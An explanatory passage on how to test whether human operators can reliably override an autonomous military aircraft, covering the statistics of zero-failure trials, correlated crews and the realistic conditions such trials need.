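A basic test is to stage the same kind of emergency many times and count how often people prevent the harm. Suppose that they succeed in all 60 trials. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

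*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 0.049

After 60 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. With one failure in the 60, it could be nearly 8%. Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
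| 0.1% | 2,995 |

It is much easier to show that an override is unreliable than to show that it is reliable. If an override fails 20% of the time, ten trials have about an 89% chance of producing at least one failure. There is little excuse for fielding an aircraft without testing its override at least ten times.

The trials also have to be independent. If six crews each do ten trials, all of a crew's results may depend on whether it understands the display. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between trials by the same crew, the 60 trials provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. Even if all 60 succeed, the failure rate could then be as high as 13%.

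The conditions matter more than the number of trials. An alert test pilot who knows that a fault is coming will nearly always notice it, so the result would say little about a routine flight. Useful trials would include the following:

- **Surprise.** The operator doesn't know when the emergency will happen or whether there will be one.
- **A long watch.** The emergency comes after several quiet hours, and sometimes just after a shift change. Sixty separate four-hour watches take 240 hours, but putting ten emergencies into one watch would teach the operator to expect them.
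- **Normal workload.** The operator has the usual number of aircraft, messages and other tasks. A fighter pilot also has a fighter to fly.
- **A poor link.** Some trials have the longest delay expected in service, a switch to a backup link, or a failure in one direction only. If the link fails completely, the trial should test the aircraft's stored response.
- **Misleading information.** A sensor gives a plausible but false reading, or the display leaves out what the software is about to do.
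- **An inherited state.** The operator takes over an aircraft that is already on a contingency route or following someone else's altitude command.
- **Little time.** Testers vary the time before harm to find where success becomes unlikely.
- **False alarms.** In some trials the right choice is to leave the aircraft alone. Otherwise, an operator could pass by overriding at every opportunity.
- **Ordinary crews.** The people who designed the system, or wrote the test, don't operate it.

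Before the trials, testers should define the harm precisely, for example as crossing a line on the map. They should count a trial as a success only if the aircraft stays clear of that line and the override doesn't cause another serious danger. Recording when the aircraft acknowledged the command is useful but not enough, since the aircraft at Boscombe Down crashed after accepting Master Override and carrying it out correctly.

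Recording the time of every step would also show where the failures occur. If operators notice late, a better link won't help. If they act promptly but the aircraft turns too slowly, the planners need a wider margin. Most trials can take place in a simulator, because nobody should repeatedly send an aircraft towards a real border. Some live flights are still necessary to check that the simulator reproduces the delays, displays and manoeuvres accurately.

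A good result applies only to the software version the crews tested. Repeating all 60 trials after each update to a YFQ-44A's mission software would be expensive, so a reasonable compromise would be to repeat the hardest ones and run the full set again if the crews do noticeably worse.
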